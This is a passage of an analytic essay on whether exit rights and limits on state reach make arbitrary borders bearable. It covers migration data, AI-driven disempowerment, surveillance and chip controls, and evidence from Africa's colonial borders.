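Several philosophers and economists have defended arbitrary jurisdictions by pointing to the freedom to leave them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a framework of many communities that people could join and leave as they liked. A community could have rules that Nozick would never let a state impose, such as a ban on private property, because its members had chosen to live there. Chandran Kukathas went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of islands, each under its own authority, which didn't have to be just or match any nation as long as people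 could leave.

*The Limits of Liberalism*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, applies the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of competition to boundaries. Hayek saw competition as a way to discover things that nobody could have worked out beforehand, such as which products people want. The essay argues that good boundaries depend on the circumstances of a time and place, so philosophical speculation can't fully replace trial and error in finding them. An existing boundary can be tested by whether people agreed to it in advance or by whether they can leave it afterwards, and the essay argues that theorists have undervalued the second test.

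Leaving has an advantage over agreement in advance because it needs no electorate. Agreement in advance leads back to the regress in the boundary problem, since somebody has to decide whose agreement counts. Irish and British citizens may live and work in either country, so a nationalist in Newry who can't stand British rule can move to Dundalk, less than twenty miles away, and live under Irish rule. That probably makes the Irish border easier to bear, though he would have to give up his home and would still say that the border should have moved instead.

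Hume's *Of the Original Contract* (1748) gave the classic reply to the idea that people consent to a government by not leaving it. Hume argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no real choice about where to live. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. We could say that the man accepts the captain's authority by staying on board, but his only alternative is to jump into the ocean and drown. In the terms of the game, his *E* is very far below 0.

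Kukathas would answer that a person is still free to leave even if leaving is very hard. That seems too hasty. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin pointed out that a girl whose community gives her little schooling and no money of her own may have the most reason to leave and be the least able to. If her community can decide how hard it is to leave, her freedom to do so is a poor check on its power.

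A better defence of the ability to leave doesn't rely on consent. Even if some people can't leave, perhaps others can, and a government that wants to keep them will treat everyone well. This sometimes happens, as when a city improves its parks to attract engineers and cleaners get to use them too. But it works only if the government can't limit the better treatment to the people it wants to keep. The Mexican governments could treat skilled and unskilled people differently, and so could the East German officials who sorted applications.

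People who want to leave a state also need another state to admit them. Nozick's communities can compete for members because he imagines that dissatisfied people can always start a new one, but existing states claim nearly all the habitable land. If every state let people leave but none let anyone in, nobody could use their right to leave. States decide whom to admit largely by citizenship, which most people get at birth and some philosophers regard as an unjust privilege. The argument that arbitrary borders are acceptable because people can leave therefore depends on those borders being fairly open.

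### How many people can go

There were 304 million international migrants in mid-2024, or about 3.7% of the world's population, according to the IOM's *World Migration Report 2026* (2026). The United Nations puts the 1990 figure at 154 million, or 2.9%. The number of migrants has nearly doubled since then, but their share of the world's population has grown only modestly.

Many more would like to move. Gallup surveyed over 144,000 adults in 140 countries in 2025, and 15% said they would move to another country permanently if they could. NextShark's *Fewer migrants see America as their future amid tougher US immigration policies* puts this at about 900 million adults, roughly three times the number of migrants in the world. The share has been fairly stable; Ray and Pugliese's *Desire to Migrate Remains at Record High* reported 16% for 2023. People can say they would like to move without ever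 trying to, so these answers can't show how many tried and failed.

The United States is still the most popular destination among would-be migrants, but it has become less popular. Ray and Pugliese, in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, found that 15% named it as their first choice in 2025, down from 24% in 2007–2009. People who give up on one rich country can still consider others, such as Canada, which came second with 9%.

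People leaving a democracy usually need permission only from the country they want to enter, while people leaving an autocracy often need it from their own government as well. By Michel and colleagues' count, roughly two in three autocracies controlled departure between 2008 and 2020, for example by requiring exit visas, banning named people from travelling or withholding passports. Eritrea and North Korea let almost no one leave. China, Singapore and Thailand were among the countries that restricted access to passports in 2020. Democracies can restrict departure too, especially in wartime, as Ukraine has done since 2022 by barring most men of fighting age from leaving.

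The small number of migrants doesn't prove whether exit matters. People can benefit from a threat to leave that they never carry out. Some of the 85% who told Gallup they would stay are happy where they are, and others may never have thought that people like them could leave. But 900 million people say they would rather leave the country they live in, and that is a large number. If exit made inherited borders tolerable, it did so mainly for people whom some other country wanted.

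### If the state needs its people less

AI could reduce *L*, the value to a government of a loyal citizen. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that need shrinks, and governments and companies lose one of their main reasons to pay attention to what people want. This can happen without anyone seizing power or any AI rebelling. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the process to oil's effect on the politics of some oil-exporting countries.

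A nurse, for example, might start in the first row of the table. Her *L* is 1.5, because her hospital needs her and she will pay taxes for another thirty years. She can complain about a new tax and win. Then machines take over most of nursing, and her *L* drops to 0.4. The government no longer minds losing her, so she is better off leaving, with an *E* of 0.3. But hospitals abroad have bought the same machines. Countries give nurses work visas because they need nurses, so her *E* depends on how much some other government values her. If every rich country stops needing nurses at about the same time, her *E* might fall to −0.1, and she would then stay in her country and put up with the tax.

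A falling *L* wouldn't necessarily stop people from leaving. East Germany let pensioners leave more readily than doctors, and a government that needed nobody's work might let almost anybody go. People would then get exit visas more easily but have more trouble finding a country that would take them.

Some evidence supports the comparison with oil. Clark and colleagues use their model to explain why income from natural resources often goes along with authoritarian rule. A government that depends on taxes has to bargain with the people who pay them, and selling oil lets it avoid that. They argue that the effect depends on the resource's share of government revenue, not on how much of the resource the country has. By that reasoning, a country could have an enormous AI industry and remain safe for its citizens as long as most of the state's income still came from them.

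They also argue that resource income mostly stops democracies from forming and does much less harm to those that already exist. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States were all established democracies before the money came in, and Norway kept its elections after it got rich from oil. This is probably the best evidence against the disempowerment argument. A democratic government needs votes to stay in office, and machines can't cast them.

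Oil revenue replaced some of the taxes Norwegians paid, but the government still needed them for nearly everything else, including teaching in schools, staffing ministries and making arrests. AI might eventually do all of those things, and then a prime minister who wanted to cancel an election would need far fewer people to go along with it. No oil state has ever been in that position, so we can't learn from the history of oil states how a democracy would cope.

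Soldiers are the clearest example. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not fire on them. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would have fired if ordered to.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the timing. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with more and more people employed to supervise it. If they are right, *L* would fall slowly or stay fairly high, and voters would have time to pass laws in response. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process, and a slow decline could be harder to resist if no single year's losses seemed worth a fight.

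The fall in *L* is still mostly a forecast. AI already does some work that people used to do, but no government has stopped needing most of its citizens. In the war in Ukraine, drones do much of the scouting and killing, yet both armies are still short of men. Both governments have restricted departure because they cannot fight with machines alone. Ukraine has its exit ban, and Michel and colleagues note that Russia has restricted the departure of men drafted to fight.

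### If there is nowhere to go

AI could also reduce *E*, the citizen's payoff from leaving. Some East Germans got out because a guard wasn't watching or because their false papers were good enough. Cameras that recognise faces could make such escapes harder because their attention doesn't lapse. Border agencies already use them, and in October 2025 the European Union began recording the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the bloc. The EU's aim is to catch people who overstay, but an autocracy could use the same equipment to stop people from leaving.

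Surveillance might matter even more before anyone reaches the border. East Germany relied partly on applications to find out who wanted to leave. An AI that read everyone's messages could identify these people before they applied and estimate how much each was worth to the government. Clark and colleagues find that uncertainty about who can really leave helps the weak, because a government that depends on its citizens will sometimes give way to one who is bluffing. With better information, it could make concessions only to the people it was about to lose. Michel and colleagues suggest that East Germany, with its unusually thorough files, is arguably the best historical parallel to today's digital autocracies. But those files are evidence of what one state did with good information in the 1980s, and we can still only guess what states will do with much better information.

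AI can also raise *E*, and to some extent it already has. Hume's peasant couldn't leave because he knew no foreign language. A phone can now translate for him, explain the visa rules and help him fill in the form. This helps if the country he wants to enter will admit him.

A dominant national AI project would cause a different problem. Suppose the nurse lives in Portugal and the project, based in the United States, makes a decision that costs her the benefit worth 1. She could move to Brazil and get different schools, police and taxes, but the decision would reach her there too. She would have paid to move and got nothing back, so her *E* would be negative wherever she went. She would be in the same trouble as Gibbon's Romans, with a wider choice of beaches. (Even without a dominant project, some states pursue their emigrants abroad.)

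She might do better to move to the United States and, if the project served American citizens, try to become one. American immigration officials would then control the only move that could still help her much, and they could stop admitting people whenever they liked. This part of the argument is entirely a forecast, and it depends on a lead in AI that no state has yet.

### Taxing capital that can move

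If AI produced most of a country's income, its government would presumably tax AI, and that could change who has power over it. Clark and colleagues have a second version of their game that helps here. A citizen has an asset that earns *Y* a year, and the government can tax it at a low rate, τ_L, or a high one, τ_H. If the government picks the high rate, the owner pays it once and then moves the asset somewhere better. Let δ be the value the government puts on a dollar next year compared with a dollar now. It will settle for the low rate if

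δ ≥ 1 − τ_L/τ_H.

Suppose an AI company earns 100 a year, the low tax rate is 20% and the high rate is 50%. The government can take 50 once, after which the company leaves, or 20 every year. The threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, so a government that values next year's dollar at 60 cents or more should choose the low rate. A dictator who expects to lose power soon might value it at less and choose the high rate.

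This applies only if the company can leave. Part of an AI business is as movable as Montesquieu's bills of exchange, since the company can run its trained models on rented computers in another country. A finished data centre is more like Smith's land, because its buildings and power lines stay where they are. A government could tax it heavily without driving it away, though the owners might build the next one elsewhere. The country's size also matters. By Hirschman's reasoning, the United States could tax AI capital more easily than Portugal could, because owners leaving the United States would have fewer good places to go.

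Neither kind of tax gives the nurse much power. If the government lives on taxes from data centres that can't move, it can ignore nearly everybody, much as it could if it lived on oil. If it lives on taxes from AI companies that can move, it has to listen to their owners, as Sweden's governments listened to the Wallenbergs. The owners might use that influence to protect courts and property rights that everyone relies on, or to keep their own taxes down.

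She would be in a stronger position if she owned some of the capital and could take it with her. A share in AI companies that paid her an income anywhere in the world would raise her *E*, because another country would have a reason to admit her, and her *L*, because her own government would want to keep her money at home. But her government could weaken this advantage by making the shares impossible to sell or worthless to anyone who emigrated.

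Timing would matter a good deal. Clark and colleagues point out that rulers accept lasting limits on their power when they need investment now and people don't trust them to behave later. A government that already had all the income it needed would have no reason to accept such limits. Norway's parliament set up the country's oil fund in 1990, when the government still needed Norwegians to do nearly all of its work.

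## Limits on how far one state's decisions reach

The Portuguese nurse couldn't escape the AI project's decision by moving to Brazil, because it applied there too. Moving helps most emigrants more, because most states have limited *reach*. A state's reach is how far, how deeply and over which matters its decisions take effect, inside and outside its territory.

A *territorial* limit keeps a state's decisions mostly within its borders. A *practical* limit is that a government can see and control only so much of what people do. A *legal* limit prevents the government from deciding some matters, usually by giving people rights against it.

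Unionists ran Northern Ireland's government from 1921 to 1972 without losing an election. A farmer in Donegal, just across the border, had no vote in Northern Ireland, but he hardly needed one because the laws made in Belfast stopped before they got to him. A nationalist farmer on the northern side was bound by those laws. He could walk his cattle over the border at night, since customs officers couldn't watch every lane, and the Government of Ireland Act 1920 barred the Belfast parliament from passing laws that favoured one religion. (The Act did little to stop unionist councils from favouring Protestants when they gave out houses.)

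So the territorial limit protects people whom a border wrongly excludes, while the practical and legal limits mainly protect people whom it wrongly includes.

### When a decision crosses the border

Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* uses Japan just before the American navy arrived in 1853 as its example of a state whose decisions affected no one abroad. If that were strictly true, the all-affected and all-subjected principles would have produced the same electorate, with no foreigners in it. Goodin admits that even Japan isn't a perfect case, since closing a country affects the foreigners who wanted to trade with it.

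Other states' decisions affect people far less than their own state's do. A fishing quota binds only a country's own boats, but it changes how many fish are left for other countries. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray use a more extreme example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. The harmed countries have no vote in Texas, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

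Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) offers two peaceful ways to answer such complaints. The state could extend the vote to the outsiders, which is Goodin's ideal. Or it could affect them less, by keeping to matters that directly concern its own voters and paying compensation, under international law, for the harm it still causes abroad.

Getting a vote might help outsiders less than they expect. The Maldives, which rising seas may cover, has fewer than 300,000 voters. If all of them voted in an American presidential election, they would cast fewer than one vote in 500. Miller argues more generally that a vote helps a group only if it changes the result, and that a majority may even harden its position when newcomers challenge it.

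Bangladesh has the opposite problem. It has more than 120 million voters, enough to outnumber the supporters of either American party, and they would be voting on American schools as well as American emissions. Goodin argued in 2007 that this would do no harm. If people vote on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that people also vote out of prejudice, or because they dislike how others live. Lagerspetz also points out that if Goodin were right, no region would ever have a good reason to want autonomy, because a bigger electorate could never hurt it. The objection is strong. Giving Bangladeshis a vote to correct their wrongful exclusion could wrongly place Americans in an electorate dominated by foreigners.

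Goodin's later proposal avoids most of this. He would add a higher level of government, elected by everyone affected, to handle only matters that cross borders. Local voters would still decide local matters. But the United States and China would have to accept a government above them, and neither has shown any interest in that.

Compensation has worked at least once. In the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000, and an international tribunal later awarded another $78,000 and ordered limits on the fumes. The American farmers got this without a vote in Canada. It helped that the fumes came from one known smelter and that both governments had agreed to obey the tribunal.

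Carbon dioxide is much harder to deal with in this way because it has millions of sources. The United States has produced about a quarter of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels since the industrial revolution, and Bangladesh less than 1%. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states harmed by climate change might be owed compensation, but its opinion isn't binding. Fung and Gray describe weaker remedies, such as letting outsiders speak before a decision or requiring officials to review its effects on them. These would be easier to introduce, but officials could comply with them and still go ahead with the decision.

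### Laws written for foreigners

A smelter's fumes cross a border by accident, but states also deliberately pass laws that apply to foreigners abroad. For example, they have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who forges their currency, wherever the forger lives. Goodin thinks foreigners should have a vote at least on the laws that apply to them. Miller calls their subjection to these laws hypothetical, since most of them have never heard of the laws.

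In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius reply that people can be subject to a law that nobody is likely to use against them. In 2012 the US government announced that it would not prosecute or deport many immigrants brought to the country illegally as children. Immigration law still applied to them, and President Trump later tried to end the policy.

Miller also suggested in 2009 that outsiders might deserve a vote if a state applied a significant portion of its laws to them. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) object that nobody can count laws sensibly, because a parliament can put the same ten duties into one act or into ten. A few laws may also carry the heaviest penalties, or cover the things a person most wants to do. They argue that to say which laws matter, we have to ask how much each one affects people, which is the question the all-subjected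 principle was supposed to avoid. They conclude that the all-subjected principle may work best as one part of the all-affected principle.

Miller is right about forgery, since a law against forging dollars takes away nothing most people would miss. But the objection to counting laws is also right. Sanctions may be the only American laws a shopkeeper in Tehran has ever felt, but she has felt them every time she tried to pay a foreign supplier.

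Miller thinks such laws extend a state's domain too far. His remedy is for states to stop making them and cooperate against cross-border crime, rather than to give her a vote. He makes an exception for self-defence, such as stopping an imminent terrorist attack. If states followed this advice, they would restore much of the territorial limit. But powerful states find these laws useful, and a government can describe almost any of them as self-defence.

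### What a state can see and control

*Autonomous power of the state* (1984), by the sociologist Michael Mann, draws the standard distinction between two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. *Infrastructural power* is a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

An eighteenth-century Chinese emperor had enormous despotic power and could have almost anyone put to death. But a single county magistrate might be responsible for 200,000 people, so most people rarely dealt with the state. A Danish prime minister has no such power over life and death, but before Danes file a tax return, the tax office already knows what nearly everyone earned.

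People can more easily tolerate the wrong rulers if those rulers seldom reach them. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott argued that many of the hill peoples of mainland Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the rice-growing kingdoms below. The steep ground slowed armies. Some of these peoples grew root crops, which they could leave in the ground until needed, so tax collectors had trouble finding or seizing the harvest.

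The historian Victor Lieberman thinks Scott exaggerated how many hill people were fugitives, and the written evidence is thin, partly because these societies kept few records. Scott said his account stops applying around 1950, once states had roads, aircraft and telephones that could reach the hills.

A state also has to know who people are. Scott's earlier book, *Seeing Like a State* (1998), describes how officials made populations *legible*, or easy to identify and count. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines had local officials hand out surnames from an alphabetical catalogue, because many Filipinos had no hereditary surname. In some towns almost everyone got a surname starting with the same letter.

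Better records can also help people, since a government that can find everybody can send them pensions and vaccines. Whether people should fear infrastructural power depends on who controls it and what the law forbids them to do with it.

### What a state may not decide

Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal democracy would not limit who could vote but would firmly limit what voters could decide. He says any reason for counting people's votes is also a reason not to let a vote authorise genocide or torture. On this view, rights that limit what voters can decide are part of democracy. They are especially valuable to a permanent minority, whose members can keep their homes and freedom even if they lose every election.

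Goodin admits that a majority can vote for genocide despite legal limits, so those limits protect people only to the extent that courts and officials uphold them.

Legal limits on a state also tend not to apply when it acts abroad. In 1986 American agents searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches did not cover him, because he was a foreigner and the homes were abroad. If the agents had done the same to an American in San Diego, a court could have thrown out the evidence. A foreigner within another state's reach can therefore be worse off than its citizens, because he has neither a vote there nor the rights meant to protect people who are outvoted.

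### How far states already reached

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how global networks extended some states' reach. Many of these networks depend on a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or shut others out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

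The main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment instructions between banks around the world. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a European Union decision. When the United States brought back its sanctions in 2018, the EU opposed them, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks anyway.

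Mann tied the state's power to its ability to organise a territory from the centre. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026) argues that his idea of infrastructural power needs re-evaluation. Global networks are a good reason to agree, because many of their hubs are on one state's territory. Banks clear most dollar payments through New York, for example, so what US officials do at home can have effects in Tehran.

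A state's decisions can also reach a single person abroad. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. He told *Le Monde* that American companies, including Amazon and PayPal, had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. The United States could do this without sending any official to Europe.

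Some states use cruder methods, including *transnational repression*, which is a government's use of threats or violence against its exiles and emigrants. Freedom House, an American research organisation, counted 1,219 physical cases between 2014 and 2024, including killings, kidnappings and unlawful deportations. The 48 governments responsible acted in 103 countries, and China had the most cases. The count covers only confirmed cases and leaves out the far more common threats made by phone or against relatives at home. In many of the physical cases, the host country helped by detaining or deporting the person, so the foreign government acted beyond its borders with the host's permission.

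The territorial limit was therefore already weak before advanced AI, although few states could get past it on a large scale. Sanctions worked best for the United States, which issued the dollar. Each kidnapping took agents and planning, which is one reason the victims number in the thousands rather than the millions.

### Reading what the state collects

Governments have long been able to collect more than they could read. Suppose the police in a country of 10 million people record 10,000 words a day from each person's messages and phone calls, or 100 billion words a day in total. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the police would need about 830,000 full-time readers, or one in every twelve people in the country.

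AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. In 2025 some small models cost as little as ten cents per million tokens of input. At that price, having a model read everything would cost about $13,000 a day, or $5 million a year. Recording the messages, turning speech into text and looking into the results would cost more, but the cost of reading would no longer be the obstacle.

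In 2012 the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by satellite for four weeks. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one car for a month used to take a team of officers, so police did it only for important cases, and lawmakers didn't need to forbid them from tracking everybody. When a practical limit like this disappears, people have to rely on legal limits that weren't designed to replace it.

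In Xinjiang, in western China, police used a data system that collected information on the mostly Muslim Uyghur population and flagged people as suspicious. According to documents leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the system produced 24,412 names in the south of the region during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. The Uyghurs clearly had good reason to want to be outside China's borders. The software was much simpler than today's, and police still needed a very large force to act on its output.

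A wider study suggests that such tools can keep a government in power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases then made further protests less likely. The study covers only one country, and protesters may have found other ways to resist, but it measures the effect on protest and not just officials' hopes.

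The technology's mistakes may not protect people from an autocrat. Suppose 1,000 of our 10 million people are organising against the government, and a system judges everyone correctly 99% of the time. It finds 990 of the organisers, but it also flags about 100,000 people who have done nothing. A democracy would have trouble justifying that many investigations, but an autocrat might not mind, since innocent people who know they could be flagged will be careful about what they say. A better model could also recheck the 100,000 at little cost.

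The same tools could make transnational repression easier. A government that wanted to frighten its emigrants used to need people to find them, follow what they wrote and threaten them credibly. An AI system could do most of this for every emigrant at once. Kidnapping would still take people on the ground, but a government may not need to kidnap a student in Toronto if it can frighten her by sending a photograph of her mother's front door.

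### Access that one state can take away

Companies and governments abroad increasingly depend on models and chips that one state controls. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this is a new chokepoint.

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had got around earlier export controls by renting time on Nvidia chips outside China. Officials in Washington can now decide, for example, whether a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia may sell computing power to a customer in Beijing, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

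*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The actual delay may be smaller, because the estimate comes from people with an interest in the outcome and the rule allows for licences.

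Miller's reply to Goodin doesn't work for the Malaysian owner. Unlike a law he has never heard of, the rule determines whom he can sell to, and he would have to plan his business around it. Miller could still argue that the United States should cut the rule back, but American officials would say that they are defending their country, which is the exception Miller allows. They may be right, since China's army could use a strong model too, and Malaysian voters didn't have to weigh that risk when they welcomed the data centres.

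How quickly a cut-off hurts a country depends on what it relies on. If its hospitals use a model that runs on an American company's computers, they can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's two models did in June 2026. If the country rents computing power, it loses the hardware but may be able to rent elsewhere. If it owns its chips, a ban on new sales hardly matters at first but matters more each year, as its chips wear out and other countries buy better ones.

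### Breaking in

A state can also reach abroad by breaking into foreign computers, which requires neither a hub nor the other country's permission. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges. An operation like that took skilled people a long time to prepare, so a state could attack only a few targets. AI that can find and exploit software flaws by itself would remove much of that limit.

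Encryption has been one of the strongest practical limits on states, because it relies on mathematics that a government can't overrule. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that models they had not yet released had made the discoveries. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are not affected.

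On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying for the United States and protects its secret networks, had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the United States briefed Britain, whose own agency confirmed the discovery. A government without a briefing would have had to wait for the announcement, and it still wouldn't know which of its systems to replace first.

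The companies had good reasons for acting as they did. Publishing the weaknesses would have revealed them to criminals too, and the companies had to tell somebody who could organise repairs. There is no evidence that the United States has used the discovery to spy on anyone. The Financial Times also reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard, so it may be of limited use to spies.

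But when people found out depended on which country they were in. Brazilians rely on the same cryptography as Americans, but had no say over who would learn of its weaknesses first.

A state-run laboratory might not have announced anything. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years so that it could exploit the flaw against foreign targets. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for doing this and published it in April 2017. The next month, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. British patients had no vote on the NSA's decision to keep the flaw secret, but thousands of them lost appointments because of it.

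A state that learned how to break an encryption method could also read messages sent earlier, because spies can record encrypted messages today and store them until they can decode them. A ministry that moved to a safe standard next month would protect what it wrote from then on, but not what a foreign agency had already copied.

### What models and chips at home can do

The best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading models, which weakens a state's power to cut people off. If the Malaysian owner's customers run a downloadable model on chips they already have, the US government can withhold little from them except the next generation of chips.

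A country that owns its chips and keeps them in a data centre at home is less exposed to other states' decisions, but it may not be fully protected. In 2025 American senators introduced a bill to require location verification for exported AI chips, in order to catch smugglers. An exporter that can check where a chip is may later be able to switch it off, and buyers would have to trust the exporter not to.

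Neither of these does much to prevent break-ins. A country can use its own model to look for flaws in its software and fix them before attackers use them. But if a foreign state has a better model, it will probably find some flaws first. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal, since a spy needs to get in only once to copy a database.

Downloadable models also make it easier for governments to watch their own people. An autocrat who rents a model from a foreign company might lose it if the company finds out he is using it to read his subjects' messages, but nobody can take away a model he has downloaded. The same copy that frees his government from Washington could also be used to read the Uyghur farmer's phone or find the student in Toronto.

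## Whether the conditions ever held, and for whom

If the four conditions made arbitrary borders bearable, borders should have been hardest to bear where the conditions were missing. In 1914 most Africans lacked nearly all of them. European empires ruled almost the whole continent, so few Africans had an independent state to bargain for them, and someone who left a French colony usually ended up in a British or Portuguese one.

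The end of the empires is a rough test of the explanation. Africans campaigned or fought against colonial rule across the continent, but after independence their governments kept nearly all the colonial borders. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011) report in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* that only Somalia and Morocco refused to accept them in 1964. Once they had states of their own, people who had rejected foreign rule were apparently willing to tolerate the borders their former rulers had drawn.

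But presidents made that decision, and a border can be convenient for a president but not for the people living along it. Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski (*Artificial States*, 2006) think the new rulers wanted to avoid conflicts with one another. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou add that the rulers also feared for their own positions.

Most African chiefs did not object much when the Europeans first drew the borders, because people could still cross them freely and their lives changed little. The king of Ketu, whose Yoruba people lived on both sides of the line between British Nigeria and French Dahomey, saw it as "separating the English and the French, not the Yoruba". His view fits the explanation well, since a border that stops nobody and hardly affects how people live is easy to bear, even when the empires on either side are hard to bear.

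### Groups split by a border

Michalopoulos and Papaioannou measured what happened to groups that the borders divided. They laid today's borders over a map of where 825 African ethnic groups lived around the time of colonisation. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland lay in a second country, which was true of 229 groups, or about 28%. The Maasai, for example, have 62% of their homeland in Kenya and 38% in Tanzania.

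They then compared violence in split and unsplit homelands within the same country, using 64,650 incidents from 1997 to 2013. The comparison is fair only if the two kinds were otherwise alike. Split homelands were larger and more likely to contain a lake, but they did not differ noticeably in farmland, malaria, minerals, earlier wars or exposure to the slave trade.

Homelands split by borders had about 57% more violent incidents than others. The American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) notes that this is about as large as the effect of having oil. Since independence, 31% of split groups have fought in an ethnic civil war, compared with 19% of other groups, and 25% have faced discrimination by their government, compared with 15%. In surveys of 88,000 men in 20 countries, members of split groups were also poorer and had roughly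 half a year less schooling.

So badly fitting borders do serious harm. Two of the four conditions, having somewhere to go and having several independent states nearby, seem to have made the fighting worse. Members of a split group can shelter with relatives across the border, collect weapons there and come back. Neighbouring armies also get involved. Among homelands near a border, neighbouring states intervened 1.7 times per split homeland and 0.5 times per unsplit one.

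One answer is that a border can be quiet without being bearable. North Korea has no civil war, but that doesn't show that North Koreans are content. A group that can fight back may be better off than one that can't. This is only a partial answer, because the split groups were also poorer and less educated.

The difference in violence depended heavily on who was in government. Among groups recently shut out of national power, split groups were 0.6 percentage points more likely than others to start an ethnic war in a given year, a large difference given that the average risk for any group was 0.7%. Among groups with a share of power, the difference was only 0.15 points. Having a share of power may therefore do more to make a bad border bearable than having a friendly country next door. The four conditions leave this out because they describe protections for people whose votes don't count.

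There is better evidence that governments had limited reach. *National Institutions and Subnational Development in Africa* (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2012) compared members of the same ethnic group on opposite sides of a border, using satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity. On average, living under better national institutions made no difference, partly because those institutions matter less far from the capital. So for many people, it made little economic difference which side of the border they lived on. Limited reach also had a drawback, since a government that can't collect taxes from a village probably won't build a school there.

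### How arbitrary African borders were

Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2025), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, study all 107 borders between African colonies and dispute the familiar story that European diplomats drew them in ignorance. About half took their final form after 1908, when officials knew much more about the places they were dividing. Earlier political frontiers, usually those of African states, directly affected 66 of the borders. The main feature was a river, lake or watershed for 63% of the borders and a straight line for 37%, mostly in deserts.

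Britain reunited the kingdom of Dagomba, which an earlier border had divided. Officials also discussed moving the border that divided the Ewe, but left it alone because the Ewe had no central state and so no clear frontier to follow. If groups without a state were more likely to be split by a border, some of the violence they later suffered may have come from lacking a state rather than from the border. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found no link between being split and belonging to a large kingdom, but Paine and colleagues think the ethnic map used in that study can't settle the question. In *African Borders*, a shorter article for the African Economic History Network, Paine and colleagues accept that some divisions may be close to random, including the straight border through Maasai country.

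The 57% may therefore be too high, but the harm is probably real. Paine and colleagues agree that African borders hurt people and fit ethnic geography worse than borders elsewhere. Their findings also don't make the borders less arbitrary in the sense used here, because no democratic principle favours drawing a border along a river or the edge of a former kingdom.

Alesina and colleagues looked for the same harm in countries' incomes. They measured the share of each country's people who belong to a group that also lives in a neighboring country, and how straight the country's land borders are, since a straight border is more likely to have been drawn by outsiders. To measure straightness, they laid grids of smaller and smaller boxes over each border and counted the boxes it crossed. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for a straight line and more than doubles it for a wiggly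 one.

Across 73 countries, income per person was about 13% lower where the share of people in ethnic groups split by a border was ten percentage points higher. This estimate allows for ethnic diversity, climate and colonial history. Straight borders were less strongly linked to lower income, and that link was no longer statistically significant after allowing for differences between continents.

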